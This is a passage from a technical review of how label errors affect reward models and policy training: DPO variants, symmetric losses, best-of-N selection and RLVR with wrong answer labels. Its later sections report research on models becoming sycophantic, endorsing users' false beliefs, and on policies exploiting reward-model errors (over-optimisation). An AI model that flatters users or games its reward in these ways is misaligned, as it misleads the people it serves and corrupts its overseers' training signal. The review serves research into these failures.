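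Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold at the average rate when flip rates vary from label to label. That seems right if the variation is unrelated to the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* tests a case where the two are related. A randomly initialised formula gave each pair a flip probability based on features such as the lengths of its two responses, and the researchers reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, so only certain kinds of pair were flipped. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with rewritten answers that make the better response easy to recognise. The model's accuracy at picking the better response fell from 98.9 percent to 83.5 percent with a fifth of the labels reversed, and to 58.6 percent with two fifths reversed.

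A model may also memorise wrong labels. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, so no individual pair has an observed share of 0.68. That share appears only across many similar pairs, and a reward model learns it only if it treats them alike. A large network can instead fit each label separately. The usual loss, −log σ(gap), keeps falling as the gap in favour of the recorded winner grows, so with enough training a reversed label can produce a large gap in the wrong direction.

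An experiment with handwritten digits in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) may show this. The researchers generated labels for 10,000 pairs of digits from a Bradley-Terry model that favours the larger digit, and trained a network on them for 100 passes. With the usual loss, its accuracy at picking the larger digit fell from 89.8 percent without added flips to 80.8 percent at a flip rate of 10 percent and 58.3 percent at 40 percent. A nine-point drop from 10 percent flips looks too steep for lost information alone. Memorisation is a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't report how closely the network fitted the reversed labels. Training on preference data usually makes far fewer passes, so there is less opportunity to memorise.

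### Random ratings and a shifted scale

Some datasets record how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another. HelpSteer2, for example, has ratings from −3 to +3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for such data. The model learns a score for each response and cut points that divide the range of score gaps into rating levels, so a small gap means "slightly better" and a large one means "significantly better".

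They added noise to the HelpSteer2 labels in two ways before training reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. In one series, they replaced some ratings with random ratings from the scale. In the other, which they call systematic shift noise, they moved ratings one step up or down. They tested each reward model on two standard collections of comparisons, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Ratings altered | Random, RewardBench | Random, RM-Bench | Shifted, RewardBench | Shifted, RM-Bench |
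|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

A reward model remained well above the 50 percent expected by chance when half of its training ratings were replaced with random ones. This is less surprising given that the replacement reverses only about 21 percent of the preferences. Of the seven levels a random rating can take, three reverse a given preference, one turns it into a tie and three keep its direction.

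With 25 percent random ratings, the model matched the undamaged baseline on RM-Bench but scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this performance as matching the baseline. It's hard to know whether the RewardBench drop is real, because the scores under shifted ratings vary by a similar amount without any trend, and the highest of them comes from the model whose ratings were all shifted.

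The shift did little harm because a virtual coin toss decided whether each rating moved up or down, so the movements cancelled out on average and didn't favour one kind of response. A one-step movement also can't reverse a preference, because it turns "slightly better" into either a tie or "better". Even when every rating had moved, the labels still contained almost all the information about which response people preferred, and the cut points could adjust to the wider spread of ratings.

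We could test the effect of systematic error by moving each rating one step towards the longer response. Ties would become slight preferences for the longer response, and slight preferences for the shorter one would become ties. The cut points couldn't correct this, because they apply to every pair alike, while the longer response is sometimes first and sometimes second. The reward model would fit the shifted ratings by giving extra points for length.

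### A scaling study with a third of the labels altered

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make the strongest claim for robustness to noise on a large scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They replaced human judges with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used the small models to choose the best of many candidate answers and scored the choices with the large one. The greatest improvement they could achieve grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons.

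The same pattern appeared when 33.6 percent of the labels differed from the large model's ranking. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the curve explained 95.1 percent of the variation in peak reward with altered labels and 99.2 percent without them. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 96.3 and 98.9 percent.

But these altered labels differ from misclicks because Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model instead of always giving the win to the higher-scoring answer. Most of the wins for lower-scoring answers therefore came when the two scores were similar, where a wrong choice matters little. The reward model's training loss also assumes labels drawn this way, so they don't shrink the fitted gaps between scores. By contrast, flipping a random 33.6 percent of the labels would reduce a true gap of 1.39 to about 0.40. The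 quality of the fit also reflects only the shape of the curve, which could stay the same while the rewards along it fell.

If the law held for uniform flips, the lost information would matter less in a large dataset. For example, if flipping 20 percent of labels had the same effect as dividing M by 2.8, √(log M) would fall by only about 4 percent at 300,000 comparisons. The study did not test this extrapolation, which also leaves out the distorted gaps.

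### Undoing the flips on average

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss so that the errors cancel out. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan did this in 2024 with robust DPO. Let g be the score gap between the recorded winner and the recorded loser. The ordinary loss is L₊ = −log σ(g), and if the label had pointed the other way it would have been L₋ = −log σ(−g). Robust DPO uses

[(1 − e)L₊ − eL₋] / (1 − 2e).

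To see why this works, suppose the correct label for a pair would give a loss of C and the reversed label would give a loss of R. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − e)C − eR. With probability e it is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − e)R − eC. In the average, the R terms cancel, leaving ((1 − e)² − e²)C = (1 − 2e)C. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives C, the loss on the correct label.

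In the running example, this correction turns the observed share of 0.68 into (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8 and restores the gap of 1.39. It restores the gap for every other pair too, so among the concise, detailed and rambling answers, the two smaller gaps again sum to the largest.

The correction has a weakness when the dataset is finite. L₋ grows without limit as g grows, and it enters with a minus sign, so the loss has no lower bound. A network that can fit labels one by one can keep reducing the loss by raising g for every pair, including the mislabeled ones. The same problem appears in the gradient, which *When Human Preferences Flip* compares across methods. In ordinary DPO, each label's gradient is weighted by one minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice, so the weight shrinks toward zero as that probability rises. Robust DPO adds e/(1 − 2e) to this weight.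 At a flip rate of 20 percent, this keeps the weight from falling below one third.

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, makes the opposite trade-off. Its loss, (1 − e)L₊ + eL₋, is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − e, which limits memorisation. But it shrinks the reward gap a second time, from 0.75 to 0.44 in the example.

### Losses that don't need the flip rate

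A symmetric loss ℓ has the property that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals a constant K. With a flip rate of e, the average loss on a pair is (1 − e)ℓ(g) + eℓ(−g). Replacing ℓ(−g) with K − ℓ(g) turns this into

(1 − 2e)ℓ(g) + eK.

For some losses, independent label flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so its minimum stays in the same place. The developer doesn't have to know the flip rate, as long as it is below one half. One such loss is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(g)), where g is the reward model's score for the response labeled better minus its score for the other response. This loss never exceeds 1, however strongly a label contradicts the model. The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so labels that strongly contradict the model can have a large influence on it.

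In exchange, a symmetric loss loses information about the size of the reward gap. The sigmoid loss is minimized by an infinitely large gap whether people prefer an answer 60 percent or 95 percent of the time, so only the order of the answers is meaningful. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for a policy to improve on its starting point if the dataset is large enough and covers every pair. With such data, the sigmoid loss would rank A above B in the earlier four-answer example, while the ordinary loss could still rank them incorrectly if direct comparisons were rare.

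The guarantee requires the flip rate to be the same for every item, except that it may depend on which of the two positions holds the better response. One of the researchers' motivating examples breaks this condition. An annotator who prefers every GPT-4 answer to every GPT-3 answer flips every label where the GPT-3 answer is better, so the flip rate on those pairs is 100 percent. The labels contain nothing that could correct this systematic error.

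Nishimori and colleagues then tested several losses on text. They trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, with up to 40 percent of the labels flipped at random, and had GPT-4o-mini compare each trained model's answers with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model's answer won.

| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
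|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat ordinary DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40 percent of the labels flipped. It led by 3.0 points with no added flips, so only part of its advantage comes from resisting the injected errors. The rest may come from handling errors already in the data better, or from suiting this task better. On HH-RLHF, its lead grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points.

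Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even though the researchers gave it the true rate of injected flips. That rate leaves out the errors already in the datasets. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping another 20 percent at random would bring the total to 35 percent, and a correction set for 20 percent would be too weak. The researchers were also proposing a rival method. Still, ordinary DPO lost only about five points at 40 percent flips, so robust DPO had little room to improve on it.

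### Ignoring labels that the model finds implausible

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduced Hölder-DPO, which reduces the influence of labels that the model considers very unlikely. In ordinary DPO, these labels have the most influence. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 5 percent, the label's influence is 0.95, close to the maximum. Hölder-DPO multiplies this influence by the probability raised to a power γ (unrelated to the clustering measure above), which is usually 2. Here the factor is 0.05² = 0.0025, so the label has almost no influence. As a label becomes more implausible, its influence falls to zero, a property that statisticians call "redescending". Fujisawa and colleagues prove that ordinary, conservative and robust DPO all lack this property.

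Hölder-DPO assumes that flipped labels would be nearly impossible under the true preferences. That is reasonable when one answer is good and the other is terrible. But in the running example, one error-free choice in five goes to the detailed answer, and such a choice looks exactly like a flip, so the method reduces the influence of both. For a pair with a 55 percent preference, a flipped label has a probability of 0.45 and a factor of about 0.20, while a correct label has a factor of about 0.30, so the method barely distinguishes them. Early in training, the model also learns what is plausible from the labels themselves, so if most labels of some kind are wrong, it may end up ignoring the correct ones.

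Fujisawa and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the training labels in OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, and had GPT-4 judge the results. When used to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Hölder-DPO won 63.1 percent of comparisons, ordinary DPO won 58.0 percent, and robust DPO won 57.4 percent. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 64.7, 60.2, and 59.9 percent, respectively.

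The trained model can also estimate the flip rate and list the labels most likely to be wrong. On film reviews whose true ranking the researchers knew, the estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20 percent and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40 percent, the estimate was 24 percent with γ = 2 and 41 percent with γ = 6. A developer would have to know the true rate to know which value of γ to trust. Of the labels the model flagged, 93 percent were actually wrong with γ = 2 and 83 percent with γ = 6.

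On unaltered HH-RLHF, Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25 percent of labels were wrong, while Cleanlab flagged 39 percent. Hölder-DPO can mistake a minority preference for an error, so its figure isn't a measured flip rate either. Removing the labels it flagged still improved every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. Benchmarks for data cleaning test this approach more broadly.

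### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

None of these methods estimates how the flip rate varies between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a loss that does. It starts from the formula for the observed probability and gives each pair x its own flip rate:

−log[(1 − eₓ)p + eₓ(1 − p)].

Here p is the probability that the policy being trained gives the recorded choice, and eₓ comes from the flip model, a logistic regression on features of the pair. These features include the average length of the responses, the difference in their lengths, how predictable the text is under the language model, and the gap between that model's implicit rewards for the two responses. Training first fits the flip model using what the policy has learned early on, before it memorises errors, and then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy.

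The estimated flip rate eₓ affects how strongly each label pushes the policy, and in which direction. At eₓ = 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the label has no influence, and above 0.5 it pushes the policy towards the response that the annotator rejected. For example, if the policy considers both responses equally likely and the flip model's estimate of eₓ is 0.8, the label pushes towards the rejected response with a strength of 0.3, whereas ordinary DPO would push towards the chosen response with a strength of 0.5.

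This correction depends on separating preferences from errors, but the labels show only their combination. An observed share of 0.68 is equally consistent with a target of 0.8 and 20 percent flips, a target of 0.68 and no flips, or a target of 0.2 and 80 percent flips. The method distinguishes between these explanations by assuming that errors follow a simple pattern in the chosen features. If people prefer shorter answers when the two differ greatly in length, the flip model could treat that preference as error and reverse it. The paper proves that the estimated flip model converges to the right one, but only if the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately.

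The measured gains are large when the errors follow such a pattern. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the method picked the better response 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.0 percent with ordinary DPO and 66.6 percent with the best competing method. On HH_Golden, Pythia-1B reached 98.8 percent with the method, while no other method exceeded 62 percent. Robust DPO, which assumes a single flip rate, beat ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback by about four points when 10 percent of the labels were reversed, but trailed it by about four points when 40 percent were reversed.

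These tests favour the new loss because the researchers flipped labels using a logistic formula on the same family of features that the correction uses. They made the task somewhat harder by giving the correction only the length features. But accuracy hardly fell as they flipped more labels, which suggests that the pattern was easy to find. Human errors may depend on things these features don't capture, such as whether the annotator knows the subject.

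The researchers also trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback without adding any flips, which tests the method on whatever errors a language model made when labelling the data. Accuracy rose from 68.2 percent with ordinary DPO to 73.1 percent with the method. But the model's answers were no better than those from ordinary DPO. They won 66.9 percent of comparisons with the starting model's answers, against 67.0 percent for ordinary DPO.

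## How errors in the reward grow when a policy is trained on it

Policy training turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour, so an error that is barely visible in the labels can determine how a system answers. Suppose annotators find a concise and a detailed answer equally good, but a slight bias towards length raises the detailed answer's share of the labels from 0.50 to 0.53. This adds ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12, to its fitted reward. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting policy.

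| λ | Odds of the detailed answer multiplied by | Its share, if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.02 | about 400 | 99.8% |

Now suppose that annotators have no lean but reverse a fifth of their labels at random. With two equally good answers, the expected share stays at 0.50, and training favours neither. Where people prefer the concise answer with probability 0.8, the errors shrink that answer's reward lead. At λ = 0.1, its odds fall from about a million to one to about 1,900 to one, but the policy still gives it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The small lean therefore changes behaviour more than the large random error does.

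A bias in the reward does harm when two answers would otherwise score about the same, which is also when it is hardest to notice. It takes about 1,100 independent labels for a shift of 0.03 to equal two standard errors.

Random errors can also make a lean worse indirectly. A flip rate of 20 percent shrinks small reward gaps to about 0.6 of their true size, so the trained policy moves less than the developer wants. The developer may respond by lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.06. If the labels still give the detailed answer a share of 0.53, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 instead of 3.3.

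### How selection finds random errors

The calculation so far assumes enough labels for random errors to cancel out. With a finite dataset, some of the error remains in the reward model and stays fixed while the policy trains. For an evenly matched pair with 100 independent labels, the fitted gap has a standard error of 0.2. At λ = 0.1, an error of that size multiplies the odds by 7.4, compared with 3.3 for the lean towards length. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02 and its factor to 1.2, while the lean's factor stays the same. Chance errors also favour the concise answer on some requests and the detailed one on others, so they change the policy's overall style less than the lean does.

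But a policy can choose among far more than two responses, and the highest scores tend to go to responses with positive errors. The simplest example is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the responses' true quality and the reward model's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the truly best of 16 responses would improve quality by 1.77 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring one improves quality by only 1.25, although the score rises by 2.50. Half of the apparent improvement is error, even though the errors average zero over all responses.

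Quality can even fall if the reward model's errors are larger on unusual responses, for which it has few labels. Suppose 1 percent of the starting policy's responses are unusual and one point worse than the rest, but the reward model scores them one point better. The optimal policy gives such responses less than 3 percent of the time at λ = 1, but as optimisation gets stronger this rises to 60 percent at λ = 0.2 and more than 99 percent at λ = 0.1. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, and it can happen even if every label error was an independent slip.

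### Noise injected into preference labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of how label noise affects a trained policy. They studied two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller, 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers paired the responses, labelled the pairs with error rates from 5 to 50 percent, and trained the smaller model on those labels with DPO.

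The experiments introduced errors in three ways. Random noise reversed a fixed share of the labels. Stochastic noise chose each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the gap between the two true scores, so most errors fell on pairs with similar scores. Gaussian noise added a random error to each score before the scores were compared, to imitate an imperfect reward model.

The win rate is how often the trained model's response beat the starting model's response, according to the large reward model. Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30 percent, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. This steeper drop fits the way flips reduce the information in labels. For evenly matched pairs, going from 20 to 30 percent flips leaves 44 percent of the information the labels had at 20 percent, while going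 from 40 to 50 percent leaves none.

At 45 percent noise, training still helped, and the trained model's win rate against the model it started from stayed above one half. At 50 percent, the win rate fell below one half, so training made the model worse. Labels that are pure noise carry no information about preferences, but the policy can still move towards chance errors in them, which may explain the harm.

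The three kinds of noise did about equal damage at equal rates. This is somewhat surprising, because confusing two nearly equal responses should matter less than confusing a good one with a bad one. Some of the difference may be hidden because the measure is a count of wins, regardless of their size.

Gao and colleagues also tried several remedies. Strengthening the penalty on departing from the starting model did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate, probably because random flips already shrink the reward gaps and a stronger penalty makes the policy respond even less to those gaps. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, was clearly harmful.

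Discarding uncertain pairs worked better, but only for some errors. Keeping only pairs in which the better response had at least an 80 percent chance of winning improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though it removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. The filter also used the true scores to decide which pairs were clear. A developer would not have those scores and would have to use a reward model trained on imperfect labels, which could assign high confidence to preferences that reflect the annotators' shared bias.

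None of the three kinds of noise favours a particular kind of response. Even the Gaussian errors are drawn independently for each response, whereas a real reward model makes similar mistakes on similar responses. The experiment therefore can't show whether a stronger penalty would help against systematic error. The earlier calculation suggests that it should, since raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the effect of the bias towards length from a factor of 11 to 3.3.

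### How a lean towards agreement grows

A well-documented systematic error is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. It often becomes stronger after preference training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for this. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For a single prompt, training to the optimal policy changes the probability of an endorsement by

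Cov(A, exp(r/λ)) / E[exp(r/λ)],

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting policy's responses. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing responses have the higher average value of exp(r/λ). For best-of-N sampling, the change is N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. In both cases, the optimisation amplifies a trait that is over-represented among high-scoring responses.

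Suppose the starting policy endorses a false belief 20 percent of the time, and every endorsement scores 0.12 higher than a correction. At λ = 0.1, training raises that rate to 45 percent. If the starting policy endorses the belief only 1 percent of the time, training raises the rate to about 3 percent. The same reward error therefore changes a model much less when the model is confident of the facts.

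Shapira and colleagues then work out which labels produce such a reward, considering only comparisons between an endorsing response and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that annotators prefer the endorsing response, and average them over pairs drawn from the starting policy. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences, the learned reward is higher on average for endorsing responses exactly when the mean log-odds is positive. If the model fits poorly, the mean must exceed a bound that grows with the misfit.

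This condition can give a different result from counting choices. Suppose annotators compare one correction with ten equally common endorsements. They prefer each of nine endorsements to the correction with probability 0.6, and the tenth, which is absurd, with probability 0.01. The endorsements win 54 percent of comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09 because the absurd one lowers the average. Very weak optimisation would make the policy endorse the false belief slightly less often.

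Stronger optimisation reverses this result because the policy drops the absurd endorsement and favours the other nine. If the starting policy endorses the belief half the time, the optimal policy endorses it 57 percent of the time at λ = 1 and 98 percent at λ = 0.1. The average reward gap predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak, so an audit that compares average scores could pass a reward model that produces a sycophantic policy.

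Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

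The reward models favoured the truth on most questions, so whether training makes a system more sycophantic overall depends on the questions and the size of the reward gaps. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it shows that their bias predicts the effect of optimisation but doesn't trace that bias to annotators. A reward model might also favour a response that endorses a mistake because it failed to detect the mistake. The analysis covers two possible sources of bias in the labels: annotators may like responses that sound supportive, or they may share the false belief in the prompt. The researchers conjecture that the second problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses.

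Something similar may have happened in a deployed system. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. This fits their analysis, but a company's diagnosis of one release is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. They also point out that most evidence of this kind doesn't show whether the learned reward or the way training optimised it was responsible.

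The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief, just large enough to keep endorsements at their starting rate. The penalty is λ times the logarithm of a ratio: the average of exp(r/λ) over endorsing responses, divided by its average over correcting responses. In the example with ten endorsements, it is 0.39 at λ = 0.1. The penalty would not remove sycophancy already in the starting policy. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, because a policy trained against an imperfect one may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers derived the penalty but did not test it in training.

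### Training on answers that a program can check

The effect of label errors on a policy is hard to measure when nobody knows the true preferences. It is easier to measure in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the system attempts a mathematics or programming problem and a program compares its answer with a reference answer or runs tests on its code. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers can recheck the reference answers, introduce a known number of errors, and measure the trained system's accuracy on problems with reliable answers.

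The setting differs from preference learning. A checker judges one response at a time instead of comparing two. There is usually a correct answer, so disagreeing with it isn't a matter of taste, and the target does not change over time. There is normally no learned reward model between the label and the policy, so label errors reach the policy directly. The results show how policy training responds to wrong rewards, but training on preferences may tolerate different levels of noise.

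Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The system makes a group of several attempts at each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask how inaccurate a checker can be before this procedure fails. They define

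J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

where the true-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong solutions that pass. If the checker makes both kinds of error at the same rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, the factor by which random flips also shrink small reward gaps in preference learning.

A correct solution earns J more than a wrong one on average. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation s, the difference is J/s. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct and one kind of wrong solution, the share b of wrong solutions then changes over time as

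db/dt = −η · (J/s) · b²(1 − b)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps. Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is positive, wrong solutions become rarer, and if it is negative, they take over. At J = 0, training has no consistent direction. The equation also shows that the system can't learn from a problem it never solves, because b = 1 makes the right-hand side zero.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly changing the results of the checks. The table shows its accuracy on other problems after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

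| Wrong solutions passed | Correct solutions rejected | J | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changes near J = 0, as predicted. In the two runs at J = 0.3, passing wrong solutions did more harm than rejecting correct ones, which the equation can explain. When about 87 percent of attempts are wrong, as they were at the start, a checker that rejects correct solutions but never passes wrong ones produces rewards with a smaller standard deviation, s, than a checker with the opposite error. This makes J/s about 2.3 times as large.

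At J = −0.1, accuracy fell almost to zero, although the equation predicts a slow decline for so small a value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the training software may have contributed, because it gave no reward to responses that exceeded the length limit.

They summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": as long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 training steps, when the runs at J = 0.3 had achieved less than half of the gain from perfect checks. The theory also gives this result only for training without a penalty for departing from the starting policy. With a penalty, learning stops when the effect of the reward balances that of the penalty, and a noisier checker leaves more wrong solutions when this happens. The penalty also prevents total collapse when J is negative, though the policy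 still ends up worse than it started.

### Wrong answers that the policy can reach

Both the theory and the experiment treat each check as a new random draw. But a wrong reference answer makes the checker reject every correct solution to that problem and pass every solution that repeats the error. J is then negative for that problem if the system ever gives that wrong answer, however accurate the checker is on average.

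*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inactive and active wrong labels. A wrong label is inactive if the policy never produces the answer it specifies. Every attempt then fails and gets the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and the problem is wasted but does no other harm. A wrong label is active if the policy sometimes produces its answer, because training then makes that answer more likely.

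Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. They created inactive labels from strings the model was unlikely to write, and active labels from wrong answers the model gave during training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of other subjects.

| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
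|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 percent in mathematics and 27.7 percent in the other subjects. With 90 percent inactive labels, only 80 usable problems remained, but the model still improved greatly. With 90 percent active labels, it ended below its starting scores. The evidence is less clear at 50 percent noise, where the two kinds differed by only 0.6 points in mathematics but by 8.1 points in the other subjects. There was no run without wrong labels, so the results don't show the full effect of noise.

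Even on problems with wrong labels, the model's most common answer was correct more and more often early in training, presumably because skills learned on other problems carried over. Yang and colleagues used this to repair labels during training, replacing a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has been stable and is becoming more frequent. At 50 percent active noise, the method raised average accuracy in mathematics from 35.5 to 41.9 percent. It depends on correct answers becoming more common as the model improves. It has no direct equivalent for preferences, because a model writing long answers more often isn't evidence that people want them.

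Wrong preference labels are also more likely to be active. If annotators compare responses from the current policy, even a mistaken label favours something the policy can produce. Labels on another system's responses may favour text the policy would rarely write, but a reward model can still generalise from them to traits such as length or agreement.

### Conflicting results on how much noise matters

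Some studies have found that RLVR works well even with wrong labels. In one widely discussed result, a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5 percent of the accuracy of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of the answers marked incorrect in that dataset and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the reference, and the automatic comparison sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in another format.

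They then rechecked the whole dataset. They had GPT-5 Pro list valid answers, used software and a second AI model to compare them, and had people inspect samples. This removed 16.4 percent of the supposedly incorrect labels. As far as these checks could tell, the labels on the other 12,769 problems were wrong.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these labels produced accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. It did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms on data with 50 percent wrong labels. None consistently improved on ordinary GRPO, including one that used the true error rates to correct for wrong labels.

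*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Most combinations of model and subject performed about as well with up to 30 percent wrong labels as with none. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even at 70 percent, but Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, deteriorated at 50 percent.

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
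|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training problems | 12,769 | 2,048 in most tests |
| Passes through the data | 3 | about 15 |
| Source of wrong labels | the starting model's own wrong answers, rechecked | the model's most frequent wrong answer |

The kind of noise does not explain the conflict, because both teams used wrong answers that the model itself had given. The choice of model does not explain it either, because Zhu and Kang used a model with extensive mathematical pretraining, the kind that Rahman and colleagues found tolerated noise best.

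Hidden correct labels could explain a small part of the difference. If 16.4 percent of the labels counted as wrong in the second study were also correct, a nominal noise level of 30 percent would be an actual level of about 25 percent. This would not explain the strong results at 70 percent noise.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counts as a loss. If the loss Zhu and Kang measured grows linearly between 10 and 100 percent noise, it is a little over 3 points at 30 percent. One reader could call that close to clean training and another could call it a measurable penalty. Similarly, a model that "keeps gains" at 70 percent noise still beats the untrained model, but it may do worse than one trained on correct labels. Even the model trained entirely on wrong labels beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt, though it scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

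Training runs also differ in how much information the labels add. For Qwen models in mathematics, Rahman and colleagues got nearly the same improvement from 8 correctly labelled problems as from 2,048. They used only problems that the model could already solve at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. With 30 percent of the 2,048 labels wrong, more than 1,400 are still correct. If a few correct labels are enough to bring out skills that the model already has, losing about 600 should do little harm. These results are good evidence that some training runs need few correct labels, but weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless when the model has something new to learn.

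The Llama results support this reading. In mathematics, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve regardless of how many labels were wrong, so the model was apparently fitting wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its written reasoning also often failed to support its final answer. Rahman and colleagues then pretrained a Llama model further on mathematics and trained it on worked solutions. After these steps, the model improved even when 70 percent of the labels were wrong.

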